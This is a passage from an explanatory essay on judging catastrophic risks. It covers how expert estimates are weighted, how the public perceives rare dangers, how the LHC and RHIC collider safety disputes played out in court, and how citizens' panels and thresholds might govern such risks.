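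A more elaborate method gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it for technical risks, and volcanologists have used it to advise the authorities on Montserrat. Each expert first answers questions from their own field whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the expert. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain the true value for only 10 out of 20 questions is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

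Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They used most of the test questions to set the weights, then scored the weighted group on the rest. It scored better than an equally weighted group in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence that the method helps, but the gain came from narrower ranges, and the weighted group was somewhat less well calibrated on those remaining questions than the equally weighted one. This is a reason to be careful about using the method for rare disasters, where experts' ranges are usually too narrow already.

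Test questions also have to resemble the question that matters. An engineer can be tested on valves that have already failed, and her answers are some evidence of how well she judges other valves. No similar set of past cases exists for extinction. Goodwin and Wright found that every forecasting method they reviewed, including expert panels and prediction markets, has basic weaknesses when the event is rare. They recommended that organisations protect themselves against bad surprises and appoint people to challenge the prevailing view. Both suggestions are sensible, but there are too few cases to measure whether they make estimates of rare disasters more accurate.

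The Forecasting Research Institute is working on better ways to elicit very low probabilities. It has also tried paying people to predict what other forecasters will say, since it can score those predictions immediately. Nobody yet knows whether people who do well at that task also predict distant events accurately. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and the organisers plan to compare short-range accuracy with accuracy over eight years, though that is still a much shorter period than the one to 2100.

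## How do members of the public judge rare dangers?

Public opinion helps decide whether nuclear reactors can be built, though few people calculate the chance of a meltdown. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people form such opinions. They have found that people rank common causes of death roughly correctly but are bad at estimating how many people each one kills. People also care about features of a danger besides its death toll. They may greatly overreact to a very unlikely danger or ignore it altogether, depending partly on how they learned about it.

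### Starr's voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks people would accept from the risks they already lived with. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between danger and benefit by trial and error, and compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of what each was worth to the people involved. He concluded that the public would accept "voluntary" risks about 1,000 times greater than "involuntary" ones. He also thought that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

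Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose about 3.5-fold when the benefit doubled. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit. Without that point, risk rose about 64-fold when the benefit doubled. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio separated voluntary from involuntary risks. The data points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100.

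They still thought that people accept more danger when they choose it and have some control over it. But accident records can't show whether people knew how dangerous an activity was or were content with it, so psychologists had to ask them.

### Dread and the unknown

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some people rated each item's benefit to society and others rated its risk of death, giving the lowest item a 10 and an item that seemed twice as beneficial or risky a 20. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

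Finally, they scored every item on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it causes harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it inspires dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

Many of these scores rose and fell together. For example, risks that people take voluntarily also tend to be familiar and controllable, so the effect Starr attributed to choice may have been partly due to familiarity or control. The researchers found that two underlying factors accounted for most of the variation. One, which they later called "dread risk", combined dread with catastrophic and fatal consequences. The other, "unknown risk", covered dangers that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear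 power scored very high on both.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review of this research, Paul Slovic reported that the more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. A hazard's unfamiliarity was much less closely related to either judgment.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, and the same two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, appeared again. Together they explained about 60% of the differences in perceived risk between items. Dread raised perceived risk, but unfamiliarity lowered it by about as much, because well-known dangers such as handguns and smoking ranked near the top.

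In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in the new study this correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, yet on average they answered that the risk from handguns was about right. That average could hide a sharp split, since Americans disagree strongly about guns. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the risks had fallen since the 1970s. This is plausible, but with so few participants, the difference between the studies may also be partly due to who took part.

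The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made a more general criticism. The strong correlations in this research are between group averages, which hide disagreement among individuals. When he analysed individuals' answers, the standard scales explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. Dread is therefore much better at predicting which technologies will worry the public than which people will worry.

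### Guessing how many people die

The same Oregon research group also asked questions that had correct answers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the typical estimates for some of the causes.

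| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by group told about motor vehicles | Estimate by group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

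People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also made mistakes about particular causes, such as thinking that floods killed more people than asthma, which killed nine times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that, compared with other causes of similar frequency, people overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimate quiet ones such as diabetes. Both groups still put the number of homicides at less than half the true figure.

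News coverage may distort people's estimates of causes of death less than many textbooks claim. In a local paper from the original study, homicide appeared 9.6 times as often as suicide, although it was less common, and such coverage seemed to explain participants' errors. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) checked this claim against the original data and two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three, but only the original participants clearly overestimated those deaths relative to less dramatic ones. The combined data favoured the conclusion that there was no such bias. Pachur thinks that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on deaths in the news.

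His test compares only the order in which people rank the causes, so it could miss errors in the size of their estimates. Even so, it seriously weakens the popular theory that people fear whatever the newspapers cover. The results also depend on what respondents think they are estimating. Hakes and Viscusi describe earlier research in which people's beliefs depended on how many years of life a cause takes away and how relevant it was to their own age group, so a student who underestimates deaths from strokes may still have an accurate idea of what kills people their own age.

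The absolute numbers are the least reliable part of people's answers. In one study, a group that heard a larger starting figure gave an estimate for botulism four times as high as another group's. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked how deadly various causes were in four mathematically equivalent ways. The causes ranked in much the same order each time, and fairly close to their order in public health statistics, but the estimates varied enormously. The form of the answer also mattered in one survey about extinction, where people gave far lower chances when they answered in odds. A poll can therefore show that people worry more about one danger than another without showing what probability they give to either.

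### Why the same danger can seem huge or negligible

Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within reason*, complained that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. They thought society gave too much weight to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and put too little effort into reducing voluntary ones, such as driving and diet.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave one explanation in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong emotion, he argued, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. His best-known evidence is an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These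 were the median answers:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times higher, people would pay 18 times as much to protect their money but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid a shock. They would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one. If avoiding the nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding the 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, so $7 is roughly 70 times too much.

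People often give too little weight to probability, but the evidence that strong feelings are the cause is weaker than Sunstein's account suggests. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but have no number to multiply when the outcome is an electric shock. They found that people were also less sensitive to probability when the outcome was an ordinary object instead of money. In another experiment in the 2001 paper, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large project to replicate psychology experiments, tested this on thousands of people and did not find the reversal.

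Probability neglect also can't explain why people often treat an unlikely danger as if it were impossible. In a laboratory experiment, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance against losses (*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, 1993). When the chance of a loss was 1%, people bid either nothing or far more than the expected loss. Everyone had the same information, so some apparently rounded the risk down to zero while others concentrated on the loss.

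### Learning from experience

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found another reason people neglect rare events in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half the participants read a description of each gamble with its probabilities, as in most laboratory studies. The other half learned about the gambles by pressing two buttons on a screen, seeing one result per press. They could press as often as they wanted before making a single choice that counted.

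One choice was between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The average loss from the gamble is 0.1 × 32 = 3.2, so the certain loss is slightly better.

- Among people who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss and 36% took the gamble.
- Among people who learned by pressing buttons, 28% chose the certain loss and 72% took the gamble.

Most of this difference could come from small samples. A typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, perhaps seven of them on the gamble. The chance of seeing no loss in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or 48%. These people saw one button lose 3 every time and the other lose nothing, so the gamble looked like the obvious choice. If the other 52% behaved like the people who read the description, 36% of them would also gamble, and the total would be 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.36, or about 67%, which is close to the actual 72%.

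Dirk Wulff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 review of more than 70,000 choices of this kind. Small samples were the biggest cause of the difference, though some of it remained when people had seen rare events as often as their true probability would predict.

The two results are compatible. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when somebody describes it to them, and too little when they learn from their own mostly uneventful experience. If a house has a one in 100 chance of flooding each year, someone who lives there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing a flood. In the United States, the typical household with federal flood insurance has kept it for only two to four years, probably in part because a few dry years make the premiums look wasted.

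The same thing can happen to experts, as it did to the NASA managers who came to accept foam strikes on the shuttle. People who work with a hazardous technology every day learn about its dangers mainly from experience, while the public mostly reads descriptions of what could go wrong. The two groups may therefore disagree about the danger even if they have the same official figures. Neither experience nor description is a safe guide to a disaster that could happen only once, since nobody can have experienced it beforehand and a vivid description doesn't make it more likely.

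### More deaths, little more concern

Expected loss doubles when the number of deaths doubles, but people's concern usually rises much more slowly. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. People therefore required about 11 times as many lives saved for the same grant when the disease killed more people. They seem to have been judging the share of victims saved as well as the number.

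Human extinction is the most severe of these dangers. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was by far the greater, because only extinction would end all future generations. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether other people agree in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but only 23% of a British sample thought the step from 80% dying to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying.

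The answers changed a great deal with the question, as other groups in the same experiment showed.

| Version of the question | Share who thought the step to extinction was worse |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to build a far better world | 77% |

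In the standard version, people apparently concentrated on the immediate deaths, and the first step involves four times as many as the second. Removing the killing or mentioning the future made the loss of later generations easier to notice. The answers to the standard version weren't necessarily mistaken, because someone may reasonably care more about living people than about people who might one day exist. But if a one-sentence reminder doubles the number who give Parfit's answer, many of the others had probably overlooked the future rather than weighed it and rejected it.

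People want governments to prevent human extinction. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), Matthew Coleman and colleagues found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and that they wanted much more spending on prevention. Yet they thought the chance would have to be about 30% for preventing it to be society's highest priority. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, so most respondents were not ranking problems by expected deaths.

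### Values, numbers and polarisation

Disagreements about risk also follow political and cultural lines. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of their group. His surveys place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental risks, which could justify restricting business. Egalitarian communitarians, who distrust industry, tend to take the same risks seriously.

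*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan et al., 2012), a study of about 1,500 Americans, found that egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists differed most in their worry about climate change when both were good at science and numbers. People with more of these skills were more worried if they were egalitarian communitarians and less worried if they were hierarchical individualists.

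To find out why, Kahan, Peters and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave some participants a table of results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks successful if you notice only that 223 is the largest number. But 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so patients were more likely to improve without it. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime rising or falling in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

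People who were good with numbers did better on the problem about a skin cream. On the problem about a gun ban, they did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. They were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it supported their side than when it didn't, while the gap for less numerate people was 25 points. Kahan concluded that people who are better with numbers use that skill to defend what their group believes.

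This result has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of numeracy in a preregistered replication in 2021. *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, did not find it in a large, representative American sample either. Even in the original experiment, loyalty was not the only possible explanation. Someone who has good reason to believe that gun bans work will check a table more carefully if it seems to show the opposite, and a numerate person is better able to find a mistake in the obvious reading.

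The survey pattern is better supported, but it depends on the subject. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2017 that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised on climate change, evolution and stem cell research. They found little sign of this polarisation on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. A new technology does not have to become a partisan issue, and knowledge seems to polarise people mainly on subjects where the parties have already taken sides.

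### Is the public wrong, or asking a different question?

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how lay people and 15 professional risk assessors rated the same 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings tracked estimated annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have meant little else by "risk". Lay people's ratings tracked those estimates only moderately. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it far down the list and thought X-rays and swimming more dangerous than the public did.

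Lay people expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list, but their fear was about an exceptional year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

The researchers called these estimates extreme because the *Reactor Safety Study* had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. But that figure excludes later cancer deaths, which the study estimated at about 45,000. With those included, an estimate of over 10,000 was consistent with the government's worst case, although 100,000 was at least twice as high. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and an expert group convened by UN agencies expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed, fewer than either estimate.

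Sunstein thinks most of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from public error. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that people judge danger by whatever examples come easily to mind, neglect probability and overlook the risks that precautions create. He wants governments to rely on experts and on explicit comparisons of costs and benefits, so that they don't spend money on frightening but tiny risks when it could save more lives elsewhere. He accepts that officials should respond to public values. He also counts fear itself as a harm that may be worth reducing even if the danger is small.

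Slovic replies that measuring risk by expected deaths is itself a choice about what to count. A person who knows the death toll may still object more strongly to a risk that somebody else imposes, that falls on people who get none of the benefit, or that could kill thousands at once. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a long critique of Sunstein's book by Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues, argues that people's views of risk express their ideas of a good society, so letting experts correct those views would settle a political dispute without admitting that it was one. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that many disputes are about facts, and that people who wrongly think a substance is deadly are mistaken whatever their values.

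Sunstein is right about that, and Kahan's own research strengthens the point. If group loyalty shapes what people believe about the facts, those beliefs are a poor reason for a policy, even when the loyalty reflects a sincere moral outlook. But Slovic is right that better information would not remove every objection. One practical test is whether people would change their minds if they learned the correct figures. Evidence can correct someone who opposes nuclear power because they expect 100,000 deaths, but a person who knows the estimates and still prefers several small accidents to one enormous one has made a choice about values, which a risk assessor has no special authority to overrule.

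Both sides assume that the gap is real and well measured. Gene Rowe and George Wright questioned this in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?* (2001). They found only nine studies that compared experts with the public, and most had serious weaknesses. The 15 experts in "Rating the Risks" included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, so few can have been specialists in hazards such as surgery or power mowers. In several studies, the experts were also more often male and better educated than the lay people, which can affect how people judge risk. Rowe and Wright concluded that there was little good evidence that experts judge risks differently, or more accurately.

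Members of the public also disagree with one another, so there is no single public opinion to compare with that of experts. In the 1979 study, a club of business and professional people ranked nuclear power eighth for risk, while the League members and students ranked it first.

In a later tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts clearly outperformed the public, which is evidence that they forecast more accurately, at least over a few years. But forecasting accurately doesn't make experts better at deciding how much danger other people should accept.

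## Who decides whether a possibly catastrophic project goes ahead?

Physicists at Brookhaven and CERN judged for themselves that their colliders were safe enough to run, and their governments accepted that judgment. Opponents sued in the United States, Switzerland and Germany and applied to the European Court of Human Rights. They lost every time, and no case went to trial on the safety evidence. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, eight residents spent months studying a disputed kind of research, and they handled the public's side of the question better than the laboratories, governments or courts did in the collider cases.

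### Scientists and agencies as their own judges

CERN answers to a council of its member states (20 in 2008), but physicists made the judgement about safety. Johnson describes how that judgement became firmer as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which allows for a small risk. The safety group that relied on their paper wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee that advises the council said the group had provided "proof".

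CERN's physicists also avoided numbers. Jos Engelen, the laboratory's chief scientist, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were instructed to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. This was reasonable in one respect, since people often mistake an upper limit for an estimate, but a laboratory that claims zero risk never has to say how much risk it would accept.

In August 2008 John Ellis, one of the reviewers, told colleagues that they could end the argument by getting the Large Hadron Collider working. *The Black Hole Case* points out that a slowly growing black hole could go unnoticed for years, so a few weeks without incident would not have shown that the collider was safe. Internal review had also failed on a simpler matter, when four engineering reviews missed that the designers of a magnet unit had overlooked a basic balance of forces. The unit broke apart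 in a 2007 test as a result.

The US Department of Energy owns Brookhaven, so it both ran the laboratory's collider, RHIC, and decided whether its risk was acceptable. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, also by Johnson, contrasts this with how agencies treat private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when there is a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after a report that included a bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of killing everyone. It is hard to imagine a regulator accepting such a weak bound from a company.

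Outsiders can do little about a federal agency's decision to go ahead with a possibly catastrophic project. Congress passed two laws in 1946 that allow some suits against agencies, but large government experiments were not yet common. The Administrative Procedure Act mainly covers how agencies make rules and settle individual cases. The Federal Tort Claims Act offers money after an injury, which would not help if the project killed everyone, and it exempts decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion.

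### The collider lawsuits

Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, wrote one of the 1999 letters to *Scientific American* that started the public argument about RHIC. He sued in 1999 and 2000 to stop the collider, and lost. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop CERN's new collider, the LHC. They relied on a law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions. Even if they had won, the law would have required only a pause while officials wrote the study.

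Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American share in the project was too small for the law to apply. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* noted that the collider was not running anyway, because an electrical fault had damaged it a week earlier. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs take it up through politics.

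In August 2010 an appeals court ruled against Wagner for lack of standing, the right to bring a case. He had to show that he faced an injury, that the defendants would be responsible for it, and that winning would probably prevent it. The judges, quoted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), required a "credible threat of harm" and found that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". According to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, they also agreed that the US government did not control the collider. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had similarly argued, in a brief for physicists including two Nobel laureates, that the United States paid only 10% of the project's costs, so withdrawing the money would not stop it.

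European plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected an emergency request in an email that gave no reasons. BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules* reports that a woman in Germany argued that her government, as a member of CERN, had to make the laboratory limit its energies to a "harmless amount". A court in Cologne rejected her request two days before the first beam went round the machine.

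Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ended her case in February 2010, ruling the complaint inadmissible because she had not supported it well enough (BVerfG 2010). She had been unable to give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, according to SBS's *Woman fails to halt atom smasher*. The judges added that, however great the feared harm, she still had to describe at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the end of the Earth.

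MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* says that the suits failed because of jurisdiction, not safety. That is true of the earlier cases, but both 2010 rulings depended partly on the judges' view of the danger. A court can't call a threat speculative, or cite "overwhelming scientific opinion" as the German judges did, without deciding whom to believe. The judges believed the right experts, although nobody had questioned those experts in court.

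Courts can deal with a feared disaster more directly when they are given numerical estimates. In 1997 a federal court in Hawaii refused to stop the launch of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, after considering estimates of the costs and probabilities.

### Judging the physicists instead of the physics

Johnson thinks judges could have done more with the collider cases. American courts can stop an activity before anyone is hurt, and he cites a 1946 dispute over a Kentucky coal mine. The mine was removing the pillars of coal that held up its tunnels, and a railway company feared that this would send a landslide onto a passing train. The trial judge thought such a coincidence too unlikely to matter. The appeals court reversed his decision and declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would forbid any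 activity that might kill someone, including running a railway.

A judge can't check a calculation about black holes in extra dimensions, but can examine the people who made it and the conditions they worked in. "The Black Hole Case" suggests four lines of inquiry.

- **Weak theory.** Judges should place less trust in a theory that is new or that physicists are still arguing about. By Johnson's count, physicists had replaced their main argument about black holes twice in ten years.
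- **Faulty work.** A long argument has more places for a mistake. Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarf stars with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field, and for five of them they cited only a single paper.
- **Group loyalty.** The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for the bad decisions that close-knit groups make when their leaders favour one answer and they hear little from outsiders. Johnson thinks CERN fits this description, and notes that Ellis called the collider's critics "nuts".
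- **Conflicts of interest.** If a drug company relied on a safety panel made up of its own employees, there would be a scandal.

Courts are well equipped for this work because they can order a laboratory to hand over documents and question physicists under oath about doubts they have kept to themselves. Johnson later suggested comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent", but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events.

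These tests can help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but they are a poor basis for stopping an experiment. Most research at the frontier of science involves new theory, complicated arguments and a small circle of specialists who know one another. Johnson thought the LHC did badly in his preliminary review, although he took no position on whether a court should stop it. But the physical case for its safety is very strong, so his tests would have raised a false alarm.

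He acknowledged that if judges halted whatever they could not understand, frivolous objectors could use them as "marionettes" against any sufficiently complicated research. A New York court had a similar worry in 1892, when it declined to forbid a neighbour's blasting, reasoning that if blasting in the city were unlawful, all public improvements would end.

A court could avoid both mistakes by first requiring the plaintiff to describe a physically possible route to disaster, as the German judges did. If the safety review then did badly on Johnson's tests, the judge could order only a new review, by people with no stake in the project. The LHC's electrical fault delayed its first collisions by more than a year, so a few months' delay for such a review would have been bearable. But it is better to hold the review before the machine is built, because people are reluctant to abandon a project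 that has already cost billions.

### Posner's review board

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a standing federal board that would routinely review projects in certain fields, such as high-energy physics, without waiting for a lawsuit. The board could forbid any project that put human survival at undue risk.

Posner also tried to work out whether RHIC was worth its risk. He put its benefits over ten years at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He valued human extinction at $500 trillion, after discounting, and assumed a one in ten million chance of it each year, or about one in a million over the ten years. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, and the net result in billions of dollars was

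2.1 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −0.1.

On these figures RHIC was not worth running, but small changes to them reverse the result. Posner admitted that he had plucked the benefit of $250 million a year "out of the air", and he valued each life at only $50,000, on the theory that people ask for little compensation when a risk is tiny. Johnson tried $350 million a year and $35,000 a life, and found a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future people, which would reduce the gain to about $950 million. If each life is worth $5 million, a more usual figure, the expected loss alone is $30 billion. The probability matters just as much. At the limit of one in fifty million that Dar and his colleagues calculated, Posner's expected loss falls to $10 million and RHIC has a net benefit of $390 million.

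A review board could still be useful without such a formula. It could set limits before anyone applied for approval, pay a red team to attack each safety case, and learn over time how such arguments go wrong. Finding independent members would be harder. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and many of the others are their friends or colleagues. The board would need scientists from neighbouring fields to check the physics, and non-scientists to help choose the limits.

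### The citizens of Cambridge

Cambridge tried something like this in 1976. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work that needed fairly strict containment, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city manager then appointed eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked at a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer, and Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher who later wrote a history of the dispute, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

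The board spent more than 100 hours on the subject over about four months. Its members questioned scientists from both sides and held a mock trial, with themselves as the jury. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal rules, with some extra safeguards. They wanted laboratories to monitor their workers' health and include a community representative on their safety committees, and a city committee to oversee the work. The council passed a law along these lines in February.

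The board wrote in its report that decisions about dangerous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It then reached a decision that most of that establishment could accept. This is good evidence against the assumption that ordinary people would veto sound research, but weaker evidence that a citizens' panel would notice a danger the experts had missed, because the danger in this case turned out to be small.

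### Volunteers and random samples

The outcome of a public debate depends a lot on who takes part. In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops that anyone could join. People held more than 600 meetings and sent in about 37,000 questionnaires. Over half of those who replied did not want GM crops ever to be grown in Britain.

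Researchers who evaluated the debate also commissioned a representative survey of about 1,360 people. Only 36% opposed GM food, while 13% supported it and most of the rest took neither side. The survey and the debate questionnaires asked different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Still, the researchers concluded that the wider public shared many of the volunteers' worries but was much less hostile, so treating the questionnaires as votes would have overstated public opposition.

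Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting people at random, although some will decline. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell described an early example in *Considered Opinions* (2002). After a weekend discussing crime in 1994, British participants answered more factual questions correctly. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

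South Korea used a similar method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. In a first survey of about 20,000 people, 37% wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to cancel them and 36% were undecided. After a month of study and a final three-day meeting, the 471 people on the panel favoured finishing them by 59.5% to 40.5%, though 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on a promise to cancel the reactors, but his government accepted the result.

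By contrast, the small groups of more typical citizens in *GM Nation?* grew more worried about GM crops as they learned more. Deliberation can therefore move people towards a technology or away from it, so neither supporters nor opponents can count on it to favour their side.

Panels have also begun to discuss AI. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for the European Union. That April, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab reported on a forum of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants in each country would accept chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users are told. The forum was about the everyday behaviour of chatbots, so its results don't measure how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept. Meta, which makes chatbots, commissioned the forum, and a sponsor can influence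 a panel by choosing the question even when the discussion is fair.

### What citizens can judge

Randomly chosen citizens can't work out whether a black hole would evaporate, even after a month of reading. They have to rely on experts for the physics, so a panel that hears only from people with a stake in the project will repeat those people's mistakes. But citizens can say how small the chance of disaster must be, a question the physicists at Brookhaven and CERN had left unanswered. They can also say whether the benefits justify the risk and whether the people in danger are the ones who stand to gain.

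Citizens' panels may also make a decision easier to accept. More than 90% of the Korean participants said they would respect the result even if it went against their own view. The millions of Koreans who did not take part may have been less willing to accept it.

Such a panel can decide only for people in its own area. The Cambridge board could reasonably speak for the people who lived near Harvard's laboratory. But a collider accident that destroyed the Earth would also kill people in countries that had no say in building the machine, and neither a city's residents nor a national court can consent to that risk for them.

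## How should one act when a catastrophe is very unlikely or its probability is unknown?

A panel setting a limit on the chance of a catastrophe would need a rule for choosing that limit. The most familiar rule is to compare expected losses, but it works poorly when the probability is minute or unknown. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed other rules for those cases. Most of them lead to the same conclusion about mirror bacteria, but they would have led to different conclusions about the Brookhaven collider.

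### Kent's threshold

The bound of one in fifty million from Dar's group allowed an expected loss of up to 120 lives at Brookhaven. To find out what bound would have been low enough, Kent looked at how governments treat smaller dangers. British radiation policy required that the chance of an unlikely natural event causing serious injuries at a nuclear waste site stay below one in a million a year. Such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took the number to be about five. The policy therefore tolerates an expected loss of

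10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year.

For a disaster that kills six billion people, the same expected loss corresponds to a probability of

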